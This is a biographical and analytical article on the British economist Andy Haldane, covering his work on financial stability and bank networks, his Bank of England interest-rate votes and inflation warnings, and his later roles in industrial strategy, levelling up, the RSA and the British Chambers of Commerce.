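# Andy Haldane: career, economic ideas and public views on automation and AI

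## Career outline and work on financial stability, 1989–2014

Andy Haldane is a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, from 1989 to 2021, the last seven years as its chief economist. He was born in Sunderland in 1967, went to school near Leeds, and earned a degree in economics from the University of Sheffield in 1988 and a master's from the University of Warwick in 1989. He became known for his speeches, which often referred to animals. Many of them were really research papers, with regressions and footnotes.

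The profiles in the Bank of England's *Andy Haldane* and the Royal Society's *Mr Andy Haldane CBE FRS* give the exact dates of his Bank and Whitehall posts. The full list to December 2026 runs:

- 1989: economist at the Bank of England, at first on monetary policy
- 2005: head of the Bank's Systemic Risk Assessment Division
- 2009: executive director for financial stability, and later a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee as well
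- 1 June 2014 to 30 June 2021: chief economist and member of the Monetary Policy Committee
- 2018 to 2021: chair of the Industrial Strategy Council, an advisory body to the government
- September 2021 to March 2022: Permanent Secretary for Levelling Up, at the Cabinet Office
- September 2021: chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a post he resigned in February 2025
- April 2023: member of the Treasury's Economic Advisory Council
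- November 2025: chancellor of the University of Sheffield
- February 2026: president of the British Chambers of Commerce

In *Labour's share*, a speech to the Trades Union Congress mostly about automation and pay, Haldane (2015) traced his decision to take up economics to the unemployment of the early 1980s. More than 3 million people in the UK were out of work then, almost 12% of the working population. In Yorkshire, where he grew up, the rate peaked near 13% as steel, textiles and coal-mining shrank. He said unemployment affected his family directly, and that as a teenager he settled on economics and public service as a way to understand the problem and perhaps help correct it.

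Haldane first made his reputation with work on banks. The Bank of England is responsible for both monetary policy and financial stability. Monetary policy is the control of inflation, which the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) pursues mainly by setting interest rates. Financial stability is the ability of banks and markets to keep working through shocks. An economy can have steady inflation without financial stability. UK inflation was fairly steady in the years before 2007, while banks were building up the positions that nearly caused them to collapse.

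Before the crisis, regulators mostly checked banks one at a time, assuming that if each bank was safe, the system was too. *Financial policy, monetary policy and macroprudential regulation* (2011), a paper from the think tank Policy Exchange, describes how this changed after the crisis. In February 2011 the government and the Bank announced an interim Financial Policy Committee, modelled on the MPC, to monitor the system as a whole. Haldane had been arguing for this wider view for two years.

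### Banks as a network

On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Other firms believed it was party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and markets around the world seized up. Net payouts on Lehman's own swaps eventually came to only about $5 billion. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech in Amsterdam seven months later, Haldane (2009) asked how a fairly modest loss could do so much harm. He compared it to the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed fewer than 1,000 people but may have cost as much as $100 billion. In both cases, most of the damage came from fear that spread through connections.

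Haldane argued that a network of banks has a tipping point. When a shock is small, links between banks spread the loss thinly and every bank survives, much as insurance works. When a shock is large enough, the same links pass on losses that the next bank cannot bear, and it passes them on in turn. Network scientists call such systems "robust-yet-fragile". A long calm is little evidence that the system is safe, because random trouble usually hits small banks at the edge of the network, and the system can look sound for years until a highly connected bank gets into difficulty.

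Haldane backed this with data on cross-border holdings in 18 countries. Between 1985 and 2005, the holdings grew roughly 14-fold and the links between countries about 6-fold. He inferred that the same had probably happened between individual banks, which the data did not cover.

Haldane and Robert May turned the idea into a small model in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, published in *Nature* in January 2011. May was an Oxford zoologist who had spent decades on the mathematics of food webs and epidemics. Each bank in the model holds loans to other banks and outside assets such as mortgages. It owes money to other banks and to depositors, and its capital is its assets minus these debts. The share of its assets lent to other banks is θ, and its capital as a share of assets is γ. If a shock destroys a fraction f of its outside assets, the bank fails when f(1 − θ) > γ. The loss beyond its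 capital then falls on the z banks that lent to it.

Suppose every bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, with 20 lent to other banks and 80 in mortgages. A shock destroys 15% of one bank's mortgages, a loss of 12. Its capital covers only 4 of that, so the bank fails and its lenders lose the other 8. A single lender would lose all 8 and fail too, but ten lenders would lose 0.8 each and survive. More links make the system safer in this case, but Haldane and May add that when a shock is large enough to bring down the lenders anyway, more links mean more failures.

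Shocks that spread by other routes are not diluted in this way. If the failed bank dumps its mortgages and the market price drops 5%, every bank with 80 in mortgages loses 4, its entire capital, even if it never lent to the failed bank. Haldane and May thought such falls in asset prices were almost certainly a more important channel than direct losses on loans. Hoarding also spreads a shock without weakening it, because when a nervous bank calls in its loans to other banks, they call in theirs. This makes things worse for all the other banks, unlike hiding at home in an epidemic, which slows the disease, as Haldane had pointed out in Amsterdam.

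Complexity also made it hard for investors to know what they owned. Haldane estimated that an investor in a simple mortgage-backed security had about 200 pages of documents to read. An investor in a "CDO-squared", a bundle of bundles of such securities, would have had to read more than a billion pages for full due diligence.

Part of what ecology adds is a warning against assuming that more connections make a system more stable. Ecologists widely believed this about food webs in the 1950s, but May showed in 1972 that a large web wired at random becomes unstable once mα² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. If the average strength is 0.4, a web with four links per species is stable (mα² = 0.64), but one with nine is unstable (mα² = 1.44). People in finance made a similar mistake before 2007, when they assumed that connections dispersed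 risk safely.

Haldane also used the comparison to discuss diversity, citing research on coastal waters in which as few as 10% of fish species had collapsed where there were many species, compared with as many as 60% where there were few. He argued that banks had become less diverse as a group because each had diversified into whatever the others were buying. Haldane and May illustrate the risk with a simplified example of three banks and three unrelated kinds of asset, where each kind has a 1% chance of a ruinous fall. If each bank holds a different kind, a given bank has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a million. If each bank instead splits its money equally across all three kinds, their formula puts a given bank's chance of failing at only 4.5 in a million. But the banks are now identical, so if one fails they all do, which makes a joint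 failure 4.5 times as likely as before.

Haldane and May call their models deliberately oversimplified, and they concede that ecosystems are the survivors of long evolution, while banks are recent and governments prop up the largest. *Nature* ran two responses in the same issue, which Scientific American reported in *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* The physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical validation before anyone based policy on a toy model, and asked who would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux thought it essential to use what was known about networks. Johnson seems right about numbers, since nobody could derive a capital requirement from the model. But his objection doesn't undermine the qualitative claim that checking banks individually misses the losses they inflict on each other.

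Haldane and May therefore proposed setting each bank's capital by the harm its failure would do to everyone else, so that large, well-connected "super-spreaders" would hold much more. Regulators had previously tried to give every bank the same small chance of failing. Haldane and May also wanted buffers that rise in booms, central clearing houses for derivatives (provided the clearing houses were extremely robust), and separation between kinds of banking so that problems in one would not spread to the others.

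### "The dog and the frisbee"

Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that a financial system this hard to understand should be governed by very simple rules. Haldane wrote the paper, *The dog and the frisbee*, with Vasileios Madouros, a Bank economist, for the Federal Reserve's annual gathering at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, without solving any equations of motion.

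The argument depends on a distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A rule that responds to every detail does best under risk. Under uncertainty, somebody has to estimate the odds from past data, and a complicated model with little data fits accidents of the past, which statisticians call over-fitting. Haldane and Madouros cite a study of investors in which splitting money equally across assets beat mathematically optimised portfolios unless the optimiser had some 250 years of data. They also simulated share prices from a known formula. With less than about two years of prices, a model simpler than the true one made better predictions. The true model predicted better only after some 400 years. They call this experiment only illustrative, since it uses one hypothetical process.

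Bank regulation had become more complex. The Basel accords are the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, meaning shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses. The first, in 1988, was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five risk classes. Basel II, in 2004, ran to 347 pages and let banks use their own models to judge how risky their loans were, offering lower capital requirements to encourage them to do so. Basel III, in 2010, brought the total to 616 pages. A large bank might now estimate several million parameters, many from 20 to 30 years of data or less. Page counts are a crude measure of this complexity, since the 616 pages also cover liquidity and the simple leverage rule that Haldane favoured.

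Two measures of a bank's strength are at issue:

- The *risk-weighted capital ratio* is capital divided by assets after scaling each asset by its estimated risk.
- The *leverage ratio* is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4. Its models rate many of those assets as safe, so its risk-weighted assets are only 40. Its risk-weighted capital ratio is therefore 4/40, or 10%, which is above the 8% minimum of the first Basel accord. Its leverage ratio is 4/100, or 4%, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. Such a fall is very unlikely if the models are right, but the case for looking at the leverage ratio is that they may be wrong.

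Haldane and Madouros tested whether risk-weighted ratios or leverage ratios had better distinguished the banks that failed from those that survived. Their first sample was about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Risk-weighted ratios before the crisis did not differ significantly between the two groups, but leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the failed banks, a difference significant at the 1% level. The result held when they controlled for national economic growth and credit.

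They then tested both ratios on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. The ranking reversed, with the risk-weighted ratio significant at the 1% level and the leverage ratio not significant. They suggest that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. Alternatively, since American banks already faced a leverage rule, some may have met it while holding riskier assets, which would make the leverage ratio a less reliable signal.

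To choose between these, they compared a five-indicator model of bank failure with simpler models. They fitted each model to random samples of the American banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the full model did worse than simply assuming the average failure rate. With 1,000, it still did worse than a single measure of liquid assets. This is decent evidence that simple models predict better when data are scarce. It gives little support to the leverage ratio in particular, because the indicator that did best was liquidity.

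The banking industry emphasised the American figures. In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, The Clearing House, a trade body for large banks, described its own test on 8,000 US banks, in which banks with *higher* leverage ratios were more likely to fail after controlling for risk-weighted ratios. The Clearing House has an obvious interest in this result, but the regression in *The dog and the frisbee* that includes both ratios has the same sign, so Haldane's side cannot simply dismiss the finding.

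Later work by Aikman and colleagues supports Haldane's view on large banks. They found that simple indicators such as leverage often outperformed complex ones in predicting which large banks failed in the crisis. But their team included Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, whose preliminary results Haldane and Madouros had used. The work is therefore closer to a fuller version of the same research than to an independent check, and all of the evidence comes from one crisis.

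The American results give some support to a standard objection to leverage ratios, which is that banks have an incentive to switch from government bonds to speculative property lending if both require the same capital per dollar. In the invented example, if that switch doubled risk-weighted assets from 40 to 80, the risk-weighted ratio would halve to 5%, reflecting the added risk, while the leverage ratio would stay at 4%.

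Haldane and Madouros accepted the point and proposed using both measures on a more equal footing, because banks can game either one in ways that the other would reveal. For the largest banks, they favoured putting the leverage ratio first. They also thought the Basel III minimum of 3% was too low. In their view, about 4% would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms in the crisis, and protecting the world's largest banks against failure would have required more than 7%.

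Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimated that banks bound by a leverage ratio took more risk, raising their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. They concluded that the additional capital should outweigh the added risk.

Haldane had wanted a leverage ratio well before Jackson Hole. Britain had none under the first two Basel accords, though the US and Canada did, according to *Capital adequacy of banks*, a 2014 speech in the Bank for International Settlements' collection. In November 2009 he called it "an easy win", a line that May later put on a lecture slide. Basel III had already adopted a leverage ratio by 2012, so the Jackson Hole speech did not bring that about, and the order of priority that Haldane wanted to reverse remains largely unchanged. The Bank of England's *The bank capital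 framework* still states its 2026 benchmark for the banking system, about 13%, as a share of risk-weighted assets. Sam Woods, head of the UK's bank regulator, defended the leverage ratio in 2025, calling the idea of excluding highly rated government bonds from it highly risky, as City AM reported in *Banking watchdog boss warns easing capital rules ‘highly risky’*.

Speaking in London on 29 October 2012, Haldane said that the Occupy protesters, who had camped in financial districts the year before, had been right to criticise the financial sector and had pushed bankers and politicians to behave more morally. The remarks were unusual for a serving central banker and made front pages outside the financial press. That December he told the BBC that the crisis had cost as much in lost income and output as a world war. He also said that bankers' pay had risen from the same level as doctors' and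 lawyers' in 1980 to four times as much by 2006, and needed to come back down.

By April 2014 he was extending the network argument beyond banks, warning that asset managers could also be too big to fail. In June he moved to the monetary side of the Bank as chief economist, with a vote on interest rates.

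## Chief economist of the Bank of England, 2014–2021

The Bank's chief economist leads the staff who analyse the economy for the MPC and also has a vote on the committee, which aims to keep consumer price inflation at 2%. The committee sets Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays on money commercial banks hold with it. Since 2009 it has also used quantitative easing (QE), in which the Bank creates money to buy bonds, mostly government bonds. The purchases push up bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. Bank staff brief the committee in a full day of presentations. In his farewell speech, *Thirty years of hurt, never stopped me dreaming*, Haldane (2021) recalled giving the first of these presentations in 1997, when every screen in the room went blank.

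### Interest rates near zero

By September 2015 Bank Rate had been at 0.5% for six years. In *How low can you go?*, a speech to a chamber of commerce in Northern Ireland, Haldane (2015) argued that it might stay low even as the economy recovered, though most economists expected it to rise.

Economists call this difficulty the zero lower bound. If banks charged savers 2% a year to hold deposits, savers could withdraw their money as banknotes, which always pay 0%. A central bank therefore can't push interest rates far below zero, however weak the economy is.

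In the 1990s, interest rates around the world averaged about 4% after inflation. With a 2% inflation target, this meant official rates of about 6% in normal times. By 2015 the 4% had fallen to roughly zero, so a normal official rate would be only about 2%. But central banks had typically cut rates by 3 to 5 percentage points in a downturn, and recessions came along every 3 to 10 years. Haldane's colleagues had traced most of the fall to slow-moving causes, such as weaker growth and demographic change, so he didn't expect it to reverse quickly. He considered three ways to get more room:

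- *A 4% inflation target.* This would add 2 points of room, and studies found little extra harm from 4% inflation. But the studies covered periods when inflation was high and falling, and a deliberate rise might unsettle people's expectations. In surveys, the British public if anything wanted a lower target.
- *Permanent QE.* One study by Bank economists found that purchases worth 1% of GDP raised GDP by about 0.3% at their peak. But the effect depends heavily on how stressed markets are. Permanent purchases would also blur the line between monetary policy and government borrowing, and could disrupt other countries through exchange rates.
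- *Negative interest on cash.* The state could abolish banknotes, or issue a digital currency on which it could charge interest.

Haldane advised against the first and doubted the second. He found the digital currency the most interesting, though he didn't know whether the public would accept it or how to keep it private and secure.

Haldane was right that interest rates would fall to their lower limit again, though the cause was a pandemic. The Bank cut Bank Rate to 0.1% in March 2020. In June 2021 its staff were still preparing for a possible negative rate, but the committee never set one.

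Haldane thought that a slowdown in emerging economies and low inflation at home might require a rate cut. City AM's *The Bank of England’s chief economist Andy Haldane says next interest rates* contrasted his view with that of the governor, Mark Carney, who had been preparing people for a rise. Haldane nonetheless kept voting with the majority. The committee cut Bank Rate to 0.25% in August 2016, but this followed the Brexit referendum rather than the emerging-market crisis he had feared.

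### The "Michael Fish" remark and a first dissent

In January 2017 Haldane called economists' failure to foresee the 2008 crash their "Michael Fish" moment. Fish, a BBC weatherman, had told viewers in October 1987 that no hurricane was coming, hours before a storm devastated southern England. According to BBC News' *Crash was economists' 'Michael Fish' moment, says Andy Haldane*, Haldane described economists' models as narrow, fragile and adequate only while the economy was calm. He hoped economists could improve as weather forecasters had since 1987, by using far more data.

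The remark was about 2008, but it is easily mistaken for an admission about Brexit because Haldane made one at the same event. He said it was a "fair cop" that the Bank had expected a sharper slowdown after the referendum than had happened. Chris Grayling, a cabinet minister who had campaigned to leave the EU, welcomed this as the Bank accepting that it "got it wrong". Haldane still expected the pound's fall of about 17% since the vote to make 2017 harder for consumers.

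Zenghelis replied in *Economists should admit they can't always get it right* that economic models are fallible and that economists should be honest about the limits of their predictions. The comparison to weather is also flawed, because weather forecasters can check their models every day, while financial crises are rare and people change their behaviour in response to economic forecasts. Haldane himself had stressed the shortage of data on crises, in "The dog and the frisbee".

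The committee raised Bank Rate back to 0.5% in November 2017. In June 2018 six members voted to leave it there, while Haldane, Ian McCafferty and Michael Saunders voted for 0.75%, according to minutes from the Bank of England (2018). The economy had barely grown in the first quarter, and the majority wanted more evidence that this was temporary. The other three were already confident that it was, saw signs that pay might rise faster than forecast, and thought a small early increase could avoid a sharper one later.

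BBC News' *August interest rate rise moves step closer* (2018) noted that this was Haldane's first vote against the majority. Robinson and Satchi, of the news agency MNI, reported that no Bank official had dissented on Bank Rate since Haldane's predecessor, Spencer Dale, in 2011. The disagreement was about timing, and six weeks later all nine members voted for 0.75%, as the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee voted unanimously to raise Bank Rate to 0.75%* (2018) records.

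### Optimism in 2020

In June 2020 the committee voted 8–1, with Haldane dissenting, to buy another £100 billion of bonds, taking QE to £745 billion. GDP had fallen by about 20% in April alone, but payments data suggested that consumer spending had already returned to a level the Bank had not expected until the third quarter. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2020) records his argument that the recovery was coming "sooner and materially faster" than expected. If that continued, the total loss of output over the forecast period might be half what the Bank had feared in May. The majority worried more about jobs. The government was paying most of the wages of millions of furloughed workers, and employers might not take them all back.

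Haldane soon described the recovery as V-shaped, and in September he compared pessimists to Chicken Licken, the nursery-tale bird who thinks the sky is falling. England entered a second lockdown five weeks later. The committee agreed another £150 billion of purchases in November. In early 2021, output was still about 9% below its pre-pandemic level.

Tax Research UK's *Inflation?* (2021), a post on the accountant Richard Murphy's blog, overstated Haldane's errors when it concluded that he "got just about everything on Covid wrong". He was too hopeful about output, but the majority's fears about jobs didn't come true either. Unemployment was 4.7% in the three months to April 2021, lower than the Bank had expected a month earlier. However, the government had extended furlough, so this doesn't prove that the economy could have managed with less support.

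### The inflation warning of 2021

In February 2021 inflation was 0.4%. The committee expected it to return to about 2% and stay there, with large but balanced risks on either side. In the speech *Inflation: A Tiger by the Tail?*, Haldane (2021) argued that the risks were mostly on the upside. The tiger image comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and Haldane had used it in 2015, when he thought inflation was tame.

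Much of his argument was that Covid differed from the 2008 crisis, after which inflation had stayed low. Lockdown had shut down supply as well as demand, so there was less spare capacity than the collapse in output suggested. The Bank put the peak shortfall in demand at about 3% of GDP, smaller than after 2008. The government's deficit before interest payments had peaked at 18% of GDP, compared with 8.3% after 2008. Banks were healthy this time and lending freely. Households and companies had saved over £250 billion more than usual because there was little to spend money on. The committee assumed people would spend only about 5% of these savings, which Haldane thought cautious.

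He also argued that supply would grow more slowly than before because the workforce was ageing, world trade was no longer growing as it used to, and companies had invested less during the pandemic. If people rushed back to shops and restaurants, prices would have to rise.

Haldane gave no probability for this, and he spent the first half of the speech on reasons inflation might stay low. But he thought complacency was now a greater risk than raising rates too early. Bruce and Milliken (2021), in *Bank of England's Haldane warns inflation tiger is prowling*, called this a "clear break" from the rest of the committee. Murphy dismissed the warning and preferred the view of another committee member, Jan Vlieghe, who said the UK was not yet out of danger and unemployment might rise when furlough ended.

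In May 2021 Haldane voted to reduce the target for government bond holdings from £875 billion to £825 billion. The other eight committee members voted to keep it at £875 billion, as the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2021) records. His plan would have ended the purchases in August instead of around the end of the year. He voted with the rest of the committee to keep Bank Rate at 0.1%.

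The vote in June was the same. Inflation had reached 2.1%, 0.3 points above the Bank's forecast, and the Bank's minutes show that the majority expected it to pass 3% only for "a temporary period". Haldane thought demand was already outrunning supply in a growing number of markets. He argued that if people came to expect higher inflation, the committee would have to raise rates further and faster.

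On 30 June, his last day as chief economist, he predicted that inflation would be nearer 4% than 3% by the end of the year. He also objected to how central banks used QE. They bought bonds quickly in a crisis and sold them slowly, if at all, so their holdings grew with each crisis. He feared that people would eventually suspect them of keeping rates low to help governments with their debts. He called this the most dangerous moment for inflation targeting since it began in 1992.

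Inflation was 5.4% in December 2021. Haldane's forecast had been closer than the majority's, but too low. Some of the excess came from wholesale gas prices, which soared that autumn. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, energy and food prices rose much further, and inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. He had predicted neither the gas shortage nor the war. He had expected inflation to come from too much money chasing too few goods, whereas expensive imported gas leaves households with less to spend on everything else. The 11.1% peak is therefore weak evidence that he was right about the cause.

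His warning that high inflation might last has proved more accurate. Inflation didn't return to 2% until May 2024. When he left, markets expected interest rates to rise by about 1 percentage point over ten years, but the committee started raising Bank Rate in December 2021 and had reached 5.25% by August 2023. The rate was still 4.25% in June 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, June 2025* (2025).

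The policy he voted for was much less bold than his warning, and it would not necessarily have prevented much of this. The £50 billion of purchases he wanted to cancel was a little over 2% of annual GDP. On the estimate he quoted in 2015, cancelling them would have reduced output by about 0.7% at most, and probably by less, since markets were calm in 2021.

### Productivity and the long tail

Productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked, largely determines how fast living standards can rise. In the UK, output per hour grew by about 2% a year in the decade before the 2008 crisis and by only about 0.5% a year afterwards. In *Productivity puzzles*, a speech at the London School of Economics, Haldane (2017) offered an explanation for the slowdown based on differences between companies.

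TIGA, a trade body for video games companies, reported figures from the speech showing that productivity at the top 1% of British companies had grown by about 6% a year, while a third of companies had seen no increase since 2000. Productivity at the other 99% grew by only 1% a year between 2004 and 2014, according to *Bank of England chief economist Andy Haldane defends UK productivity crisis diagnosis* (Chu, 2018). Haldane called these companies a "long tail".

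Haldane disagreed with economists who thought the world was running out of useful inventions. Central Banking's *Boost technology diffusion to solve productivity puzzle* reported his view that the leading companies were still innovating, but that new technology and good practice weren't spreading to the rest. According to an Institute for Government account of his views, there were lagging companies in every sector and region, so he wanted an industrial strategy that worked across sectors and didn't try to pick winners.

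Haldane put much of the blame on weak management. Harford (2017), in *Marginal gains matter but gamechangers transform*, linked this to research by the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who measured management practices and found a long tail of poorly managed companies in many countries. Harford also cited a US study in which most productivity growth came from existing companies improving existing products. This supports Haldane's emphasis on everyday improvement. But if many countries have a similar tail, bad management alone can't explain why Britain's growth slowed so much.

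The most direct challenge came from inside the Bank. In *The UK's productivity puzzle is in the top tail of the distribution*, Schneider used data on individual companies and found that the slowdown came entirely from the *more* productive companies. Haldane had thanked Schneider for help with the 2017 speech.

Both could be partly right. Suppose, for example, that half of all hours are worked at leading companies, which produce £60 an hour, and half at laggards, which produce £20. The average is £40. If productivity grows by 3% a year at the leaders and not at all at the laggards, the average grows by 2.25%. If the leaders then stop improving, the average stops rising. The slowdown comes entirely from the leaders, even though the laggards are the reason the average is low. Schneider's result is harder to reconcile with Haldane's claim that the best companies kept pulling ahead, unless the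 slowdown was among strong companies just below the top 1%.

Other explanations for the productivity slowdown after 2008 include weak investment, measurement errors, and low interest rates. Mondaq's *The UK's productivity puzzle* describes the argument that cheap money and lenient regulators kept weak companies from failing, which would make the Bank partly responsible for the long tail. In a June 2018 speech published by the Bank of England, Haldane defended his diagnosis but agreed that the problem was also worth studying by sector, region or city. The long tail is a good reason to help weaker companies improve, but it looks like an incomplete explanation of the slowdown.

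### Pay and bargaining power

Low productivity growth limits how much employers can afford to raise pay. Haldane thought workers had also lost bargaining power. In 2017 he compared the rise of self-employment and the decline of unions to conditions before 1750, when most people worked alone or in small groups. He said a more divided workforce "may find itself more easily conquered". An employer can replace one worker who asks for a rise much more easily than a whole workforce that asks together.

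Haldane (2018) returned to the subject in *Pay power*, a speech to a conference on the future of work. The UK had added more than 2 million jobs since the end of 2012, yet pay had grown by only about 2% a year, and after inflation workers had endured a "lost decade". Economists normally expect pay to rise faster when unemployment is low, because employers have to compete for staff. If workers have little bargaining power, this effect is weaker, and a central bank can let unemployment fall further before inflation picks up.

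The timing is a problem for this argument, because British union membership peaked in 1979 and fell most steeply in the 1980s and 1990s, when real pay was still growing well. The lost decade began with the financial crisis. Weaker unions may have made it easier for employers to hold down pay afterwards, but the crisis and the productivity slowdown fit the dates better. By 2021 Haldane thought that bargaining power might be about to shift back to workers, since an ageing population would make them scarcer. This was one of his reasons for expecting higher inflation.

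## Industrial strategy, levelling up, the RSA and business leadership, 2018–2026

Haldane thought Britain had weak companies in every sector and region. From 2018 he took several posts outside monetary policy that let him work on what governments, cities and business groups could do about them. The first overlapped with his job at the Bank.

### The Industrial Strategy Council

In November 2017, Theresa May's government published an industrial strategy to raise productivity through research, skills, infrastructure, better conditions for business and stronger local economies. A year later it set up the Industrial Strategy Council to decide how to measure the strategy's success and to judge its progress. Haldane chaired the council alongside his work at the Bank. The council had no basis in law, so ministers could close it whenever they wanted.

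In March 2021, Boris Johnson's government replaced the strategy with a Treasury document, *Build Back Better: our plan for growth*, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, wound up the council. In its last annual report, published that month, the council argued that successful industrial strategies in other countries had been large, long-lasting and well coordinated, while Britain kept starting again. It thought the Treasury's plan was not yet a practical guide to delivery. It also criticised the government's early efforts at levelling up, the policy of narrowing gaps between UK regions, for relying too much on infrastructure and on many small funds controlled from London.

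Later events supported the complaint about starting again. The Labour government elected in 2024 appointed a new Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, published a ten-year strategy in 2025 and promised to put the new council on a legal footing. Britain had scrapped an industrial strategy and the council that monitored it, then rebuilt both within about four years. The original council closed too soon to find out whether the 2017 policies had raised productivity, since such effects usually take years to appear.

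### The levelling-up taskforce

Six months later, the same government asked Haldane to help design levelling up, its main regional policy. He became head of the levelling-up taskforce in September 2021, with the rank of permanent secretary, the top grade in the civil service. Some accounts place the job in the levelling-up department, but the RSA and the Levelling Up Advisory Council's website place it in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Haldane reported jointly to the prime minister and to Michael Gove, who ran the department, which may explain the different accounts.

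The taskforce's product was the White Paper *Levelling Up the United Kingdom*, a statement of government policy running to more than 300 pages, which Gove published in February 2022. It explained regional gaps through six kinds of capital, meaning stocks that a place builds up or loses over time:

- *physical*: infrastructure, machinery and housing
- *human*: the skills, health and experience of the workforce
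- *intangible*: ideas, innovation and patents
- *financial*: the money available to companies
- *social*: the strength of communities, relationships and trust
- *institutional*: the quality of local leadership

The argument is that each kind of capital attracts the others. If a town loses its largest employer, skilled workers move away and new companies have less reason to come. Lenders then see fewer good prospects, and clubs and high streets lose the people who kept them going. A prosperous city gains the same workers, lenders and companies, so the gap widens. If this is right, spending on only one kind of capital may achieve little. A new railway to a town with few good jobs, for example, may mostly help people leave.

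The White Paper set twelve missions, most of them for 2030, covering living standards, research, transport, broadband, education, skills, health, wellbeing, pride in place, housing, crime and devolution. Some had precise targets. Public spending on research outside the south-east of England was to rise by at least 40%, and 90% of children leaving primary school in England were to reach the expected standard in reading, writing and maths. Others, such as pride in place, were much harder to measure.

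The plan came with little new money, and its missions depended on departments that had their own priorities. Some missions were ambitious, including the schools target. About 65% of children met the standard in 2019, before the pandemic, and 62% did in 2025. Devolution made more progress. By 2024, deals that passed powers to local leaders covered more than half of England's population, and Labour set out to extend them to the rest.

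The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money, looked at the three main levelling-up funds in March 2024. The government had promised £10.47 billion from them, to be spent by 2026. Local authorities had spent £1.24 billion, about 12%, by September 2023. The committee found no compelling examples of what the money had achieved and criticised officials for changing the rules after councils had put time and money into their bids.

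These findings are stronger evidence against the government's delivery than against Haldane's diagnosis. Two of the three funds, the Towns Fund and the Levelling Up Fund, predated the White Paper and were the kind of centrally run competition that his Industrial Strategy Council had criticised. But a plan that depends on six things improving together is hard to carry out and almost as hard to test, because a failure in any one of them can always be blamed if the rest make no difference.

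Haldane left the civil service in March 2022 and then chaired the Levelling Up Advisory Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers on the policy. Labour dropped the term "levelling up" when it took office in July 2024.

### The Royal Society of Arts

Haldane formally became chief executive of the RSA in the same month he joined the taskforce. The RSA, a London charity founded in 1754, is both a membership body and a think tank. Under Haldane, it brought much of its work into a programme called Design for Life, which aimed to help people, places and the natural world flourish together.

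Several RSA projects continued Haldane's earlier work on regions. The UK Urban Futures Commission, which reported in 2023, studied why large British cities outside London are less productive than similar cities abroad. It proposed Local Prosperity Plans, which would combine an area's long-term economic, social and environmental goals in a single plan and replace separate bids to separate funds. The RSA also ran an East Midlands Inclusive Growth Commission to help people who live, work and study there fulfil their potential.

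Another project measured social capital, the hardest of the White Paper's six capitals to quantify. The RSA and its partners, including Facebook's owner Meta, studied the friendships of more than 20 million British Facebook users and published the results in 2025. They found that children from low-income homes who grew up in the 10% of local authorities where rich and poor were most often friends went on to earn 38% more than those from the 10% where such friendships were rarest. This doesn't establish that the friendships raised earnings, since the areas where they were more common may also have had better schools or more jobs.

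Haldane's relations with his own staff were worse. In September 2023, RSA employees voted for the first strike in the organisation's history. Their union, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), accused management of negotiating over pay in "bad faith". It later said his style of leadership "concentrates power, disregards collective voices and deepens division". This criticism came from one side of a dispute, but it was awkward for Haldane, who had argued at the Bank that British workers were badly paid partly because they had lost the power to bargain together.

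He announced his resignation in February 2025, and his tenure was the shortest of any RSA chief executive. By then he was also writing regularly for the Financial Times as a contributing editor. In November 2025 he took up the largely ceremonial post of chancellor of the University of Sheffield, where he had studied.

### The British Chambers of Commerce and psychological scars

The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) represents about 50 local chambers and lobbies the government on their behalf. Representatives of the chambers elected Haldane president on 15 October 2025, according to Renfrewshire Chamber's *Andy Haldane CBE Elected New BCC President* (2025). He took over on 1 February 2026 from Martha Lane Fox, whose three-year term had ended.

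He devoted his first speech to free trade, arguing that no other policy would do more for British living standards. He spoke a month into the American and Israeli war with Iran, and a year after President Trump raised tariffs on most of the world. City AM's *Globalisation obituaries ‘hopelessly premature’* reported that he accepted that the world order had ruptured, but placed the rupture in "the achilles not the aorta".

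His broader argument that year was about why British companies invest so little. Haldane (2026) wrote in *Britain after Brexit* that the financial crisis, Brexit, the pandemic, the rise in the cost of living and recent wars had each left two kinds of scar, one of them financial. Governments borrowed to protect people from the shocks, and public debt in the G7 group of large rich economies now averages more than a year's national income. In Britain, debt has roughly trebled as a share of national income in less than a generation. He estimated that the financial crisis cost the average G7 government 7% to 8% of GDP, and that Covid cost more than three times that.

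In Haldane's list of costs, the figures for the financial crisis and Covid are for government support, but the Brexit figure, about 4% of GDP, is an estimate of how much smaller Brexit will make the economy. Lost output adds to debt because it reduces tax revenue, but by much less than 4% of GDP.

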